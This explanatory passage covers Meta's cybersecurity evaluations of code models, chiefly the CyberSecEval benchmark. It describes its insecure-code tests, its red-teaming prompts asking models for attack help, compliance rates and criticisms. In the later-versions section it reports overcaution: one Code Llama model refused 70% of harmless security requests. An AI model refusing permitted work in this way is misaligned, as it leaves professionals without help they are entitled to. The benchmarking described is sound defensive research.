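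Other gaps in the tests could have hidden abilities in all four models. The models had only basic tools, and none of the tests included a realistic company network with defenders who respond. In April 2026 Meta replaced the framework with the broader *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which also covers loss of control over AI systems. The new framework keeps the comparison with existing models, which it calls a "reference class", but also commits Meta to looking for the upper limit of a model's abilities and considering how users might enhance them.

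### Licences and later releases

Meta released Code Llama under the same licence as Llama 2, so companies as well as researchers could use it for free if they followed Meta's acceptable use rules. CWM's model card, *Code World Model (CWM)*, however, limits the model to non-commercial research and rules out its use in any commercial product or service. Users have to share their contact information before downloading it from Hugging Face, a site for publishing models.

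Meta also states in the card that it had not trained CWM to avoid harmful content in general or fully tested it for this, a reason for caution that the preparedness assessment doesn't cover. Meta offers separate filters, including one for insecure code, but warns that they are unlikely to be enough for a finished product. The licence can keep a law-abiding company from building a product on CWM, but it is a much weaker barrier to a criminal. The contact form can't record who receives a copy from someone else.

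Meta still releases open weights, though no longer for every leading model. It first released Muse Spark, the successor to the Llama family, as a proprietary model, which *Life After Llama* called a significant loss for developers. In August 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to release those of Muse Spark 1.2 (Nolan, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, 2026). The following month it launched Muse Spark 1.3 but declined to say whether it would release the weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

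Meta's argument has also changed since 2023. In *The Future is for Everyone*, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and argues that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would itself be dangerous. This differs from the claim that outsiders find and fix problems, and it could be true even if nobody outside Meta ever repaired a model. In cybersecurity, though, it depends on whether defenders gain as much from the weights as attackers do.

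The largest of the recent releases came on 15 October 2026, when Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters. Its licence lets many developers use it for free but limits commercial use. Meta gave the model extra safety training because the weights would be open, and said that it met the framework's thresholds for release. Meta published detailed results in the model card but had not yet published the full evaluation report, so outsiders could not examine that report before the release became irreversible.

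## The CyberSecEval benchmark: insecure code and help with cyberattacks

CyberSecEval tests whether a code model gives insecure code to programmers who mean no harm, and whether it helps people carry out cyberattacks. Meta published it in December 2023 as a set of prompts and programs that anyone can run on their own models. *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa et al., 2023) uses it to compare seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and OpenAI GPT families.

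The paper marks five of its 21 authors as equal primary authors and three as core contributors. Synnaeve is among the other thirteen, and the paper does not specify each author's contribution. The team thanks Rozière and Louis Martin, who are not authors, for their knowledge of the Code Llama models.

### How the insecure-code test works

The first test uses a program called the Insecure Code Detector, which examines source code without running it (static analysis). Its 189 rules describe suspicious patterns in eight languages: C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Rust. The patterns correspond to 50 entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's public catalogue of types of software weakness.

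For example, the C function `strcpy` copies text into a reserved area of memory without checking that it fits. If a program sets aside room for 32 characters and a user enters 200, the rest overwrites neighbouring memory, which an attacker may be able to exploit. Some calls are harmless because the program has already checked the length. But the detector looks for insecure coding practices, meaning ways of writing code that create a security risk, whether or not they yield an exploitable flaw in a particular case.

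The test has four steps:

1. The team runs the detector over a large collection of open-source code to find risky lines.
2. Each risky line becomes the basis of a prompt. In an autocomplete test, the prompt is the ten lines before it. In an instruction test, a language model turns the risky line and the code around it into a request in English.
3. The model under test continues the code or answers the request.
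4. The detector checks the answer, and the model passes if no rule matches.

With $N_a$ autocomplete tests and $N_i$ instruction tests, the overall score is:

$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{1}{N_a + N_i} \sum_{k=1}^{N_a + N_i} p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is 1 if answer *k* contains no flagged practice and 0 if it does. The score doesn't depend on whether the code works, so a model that always returned an empty file would score 100%.

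### Precision, recall and the true rate

On average, the seven models gave insecure code in 30% of the tests. CodeLlama-34b-instruct passed 75% of the tests. To check the detector, the team labelled 50 answers per language by hand. The detector caught 79% of the insecure answers (its recall), and 96% of the answers it flagged were insecure (its precision).

These figures make it possible to estimate the true rate. If the detector flags 300 of 1,000 answers, 288 of them are really insecure. But those 288 are only 79% of all the insecure answers, so there are about 365 in total:

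$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.96}{0.79} \approx 0.36$$

The 36% estimate holds only if the detector's precision and recall on the labelled sample also apply to the full results. They would not apply to code in general. Where insecure code is rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags, so precision falls. Recall may fall too, because each of the benchmark's prompts comes from a weakness the detector has a rule for.

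Other analysers have done far worse on weaknesses chosen independently of their rules. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran two common analysers, Semgrep and Bandit, on Python programs that worked but had failed separate security tests. On one benchmark, the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of these programs. Meta's detector also uses Semgrep, though with different rules. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 such tools, reports that developers normally test their analysers mainly on material they made themselves.

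### Why 30% is not the rate in ordinary use

Every prompt comes from a place where a programmer had already written risky code. Much of the code that people ask for offers no opportunity to introduce such a risk. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) describe the prompts in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* as "likely to induce insecure code output".

The surrounding code can also greatly affect whether a model writes secure code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to fill in missing code in real C and C++ projects. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91.0% of attempts when the similar code was secure and in 42.0% when it was not. Across five models, the average gap was 35.4 percentage points. The effect may be smaller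 in CyberSecEval's autocomplete tests, which give a model at most ten lines, whereas these agents could read the whole project.

The ordinary rate could still be 30% or higher, since the detector misses any weakness for which it has no rule. The effect on finished software also depends on which suggestions programmers accept. Bhatt and colleagues cite a study of CodeCompose, Meta's internal coding assistant, in which users accepted 22% of its suggestions. The 30% figure is most useful for comparing models on the same prompts.

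### Do better coders write less secure code?

Bhatt and colleagues found that models that were better at coding tended to produce more insecure code. They suggested that a model that learns patterns well from its training data also learns the bad ones. If this were generally true, the training methods that made Synnaeve's models better at programming could also have made their code less secure.

However, the team measured "quality" with BLEU, a machine translation score that counts how many short sequences of words two texts share. It compared each answer with the original code, which was always insecure because of how the test was built. A model that repeats the original `strcpy` gets a higher quality score but fails the security test, and using a safer copying routine has the opposite effect. Part of the correlation may therefore come from how quality was measured. That part could be small,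 because BLEU covers the whole answer and the risky line may be only one of many.

Bhatt and colleagues call CodeLlama-34b-instruct the most capable coding model they tested, yet it gave insecure code in 25% of tests, less than the average of 30%.

Wan and colleagues later found that larger Llama 3 models produced more insecure code. That comparison doesn't depend on BLEU, so the trend on these prompts may be real. But larger models are also better at predicting what the original programmer wrote next, which in this benchmark was always risky code.

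A fairer test would run the code to see whether it works, then attack it. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) did both with six coding agents in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed far fewer of the tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the results imply that about 24% of its working programs were secure, compared with 28% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. This compares only two models, but it goes against the idea that more capable models must write less secure code.

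### Requests for help with an attack

The second test has 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten categories in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods. The categories range from scouting a target to stealing its data. Specialists in offensive security wrote three kinds of prompt fragment: an opening that introduces the person asking, a phrase that makes the request, and a reference to an attack technique. The team combined the fragments in every possible way and had Llama-70b-chat make the results more varied and complex.

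Each model answers every prompt three times. A program first searches each answer for typical refusal wording. If it finds none, Llama-70b-chat explains what the answer would mean for an attack, and CodeLlama-13b classifies the answer as harmful or not. Cyberattack helpfulness is the share of all answers classified as harmful.

By this measure, the models complied with 53% of the requests on average, and Code Llama complied more often than Llama 2. The team checked 465 answers by hand and found that the measure had a precision of 94% and a recall of 84%. Correcting for these errors as before would raise the 53% to about 59%.

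The measure reflects both willingness and ability, because an unhelpful answer counts as harmless even if the model didn't refuse. Code Llama could have scored worse because it refused less often, wrote more useful code, or both. Bhatt and colleagues thought its coding ability was a likely reason and weaker safety training a possible one. The judges assessed the answers without running any code and counted useful advice as well as programs, so 53% isn't the share of requests that produced a working attack.

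Both judges also came from the same families as some of the models being tested, a problem similar to the one in Code Llama's safety comparison with ChatGPT. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed thirteen sets of malicious-code prompts, including CyberSecEval. None of the thirteen came with a standard measure of agreement for its refusal labels. Young and Moody recommend using judges from several companies and publishing a measure of how far the judges agree. They also warn against comparing refusal rates between sets, because the requests differ too much.

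### Contradictions in the paper

Bhatt and colleagues give average compliance with malicious requests as 53% in the introduction and conclusion but 52% in the results, possibly because of rounding. A double negative in their account of refusals is a more serious problem. Read literally, it means that models refused more than 61% of malicious requests in every category, which would put average compliance below 39%. They probably meant that refusals did not exceed 61% in any category.

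The paper also contradicts itself on dual-intent prompts. It first says that models refuse these more often, but later says that they refuse most when asked to hide an intruder or run an attacker's code, and help more with ambiguous tasks such as finding machines on a network. The second statement is more believable because it matches the results by category. Wan and colleagues later saw the same pattern in Llama 3.

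### Limitations and criticism

Bhatt and colleagues list several limitations. Static analysis flags some secure code and misses some insecure code, the prompts are only in English, and models answer each prompt once, with no chance to revise their code. The team also did not test whether pieces of attack advice could together form a complete guide to exploiting a system.

The CyberSecEval team also warns that a model's training data may include the open-source code used in the tests. Memorising the original code helps a model on most benchmarks, but here it could lower the score because the original is insecure. The team recorded where each piece of code came from so that developers could leave it out of their training data.

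Other researchers have questioned whether the prompts test security. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *SeCodePLT*, had a language model judge whether each of the Python prompts involved a security problem. The model classified 67.81% of them as doing so, but only 4 of the 30 prompts for weak random number generators. A weak generator is dangerous for making passwords but harmless for shuffling a playlist, and the detector often has too little of the program to distinguish such uses. Yang and colleagues were presenting a rival benchmark, and their judge could make mistakes. But their result is compatible with the detector's 96% precision, since an answer can contain an insecure practice in a place where it doesn't affect security.

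In *CWEval* (2025), Peng, Cui and colleagues object that CyberSecEval's samples depend on outside software that is hard to set up, which makes it difficult to test whether a model's answer works. Their benchmark runs each program once to check that it works and once with an input designed to trigger the weakness. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of successive models, uses CWEval because a warning from static analysis can't show that a weakness appears when the program runs.

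The second and third versions of CyberSecEval came out before these criticisms. Bhatt and colleagues had already argued that the detector was imperfect but good enough to measure a model's overall tendency to write insecure code. Wan and colleagues say the detector is meant to catch obviously insecure practices, not subtle bugs that depend on a program's logic.

### Later versions

Synnaeve is not an author of the second or third version. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) left the insecure-code tests unchanged and added others, including tests of whether a model can exploit flaws in small programs. Models complied with 28% of attack requests on average, down from 52%, but the set of models had changed, so the drop doesn't show that the same models improved.

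The second version also counts false refusals, in which a model turns down a harmless request that sounds dangerous. Several models refused fewer than 15% of these requests, while the 70B Code Llama - Instruct refused 70%. It had become much better at refusing attack requests, but it would have been almost useless to a security professional.

In the third version, Wan and colleagues tested whether a model helps people carry out attacks, which matters more than whether it agrees to help. They gave 62 Meta employees, half of them experts, an hour to break into a practice machine using only a search engine. The participants then had an hour for a different challenge, using both the search engine and Llama 3 405B. The model made no statistically significant difference to how many succeeded, and novices benefited only slightly. The study could detect only large effects, so it does not rule out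 one Code Llama red teamer's concern that models might help unskilled attackers.

Naptime, a Google project, gave models better tools and raised their scores on the second version's exploitation tests by up to 20 times, so low scores in the original set-up had been poor evidence of what the models could do. In response, Wan and colleagues agreed that such tools can improve results substantially and proposed including them in future evaluations.

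Meanwhile, Meta had built the detector into a product called Code Shield, which finds and blocks insecure code before it reaches the user. CyberSecEval's insecure-code tests can't measure how well Code Shield works, because the same rules would filter the code and grade it. Lunghi and colleagues measured the error this kind of overlap causes, on tasks chosen to trigger warnings. When they used analysers to guide a model, the share of working programs without warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but an independent judge confirmed a significant security gain in only two. Researchers still grade new methods with Meta's detector, as in *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) and *CAT-RAG* (2026).

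### Insecure code from recent models

The models that CyberSecEval first tested are obsolete, but newer ones still write insecure code. Wu and colleagues built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. Six agents had to rewrite a function, a file or a larger part of a project from a description that didn't mention security. They produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in only 25.1%.

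This doesn't mean that code has become less secure since 2023, because the tasks are much larger, the tests attack a running program, and the team favoured difficult cases. As with CyberSecEval, every task involves a place where someone had already made a mistake, so 25.1% isn't the rate to expect in everyday coding either.

The agents did best at memory safety, where about 34% of attempts both worked and were secure. The usual protection is a check next to the code that needs it, such as making sure text fits before copying it. The agents almost never prevented a program from revealing data it should have withheld. That protection depends on a decision about who may see which data, and the description left that decision out.

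When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's code that both worked and was secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models improved by 16 to 17 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro by only one point. Lack of knowledge explains only part of the remaining failures. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review the vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases.
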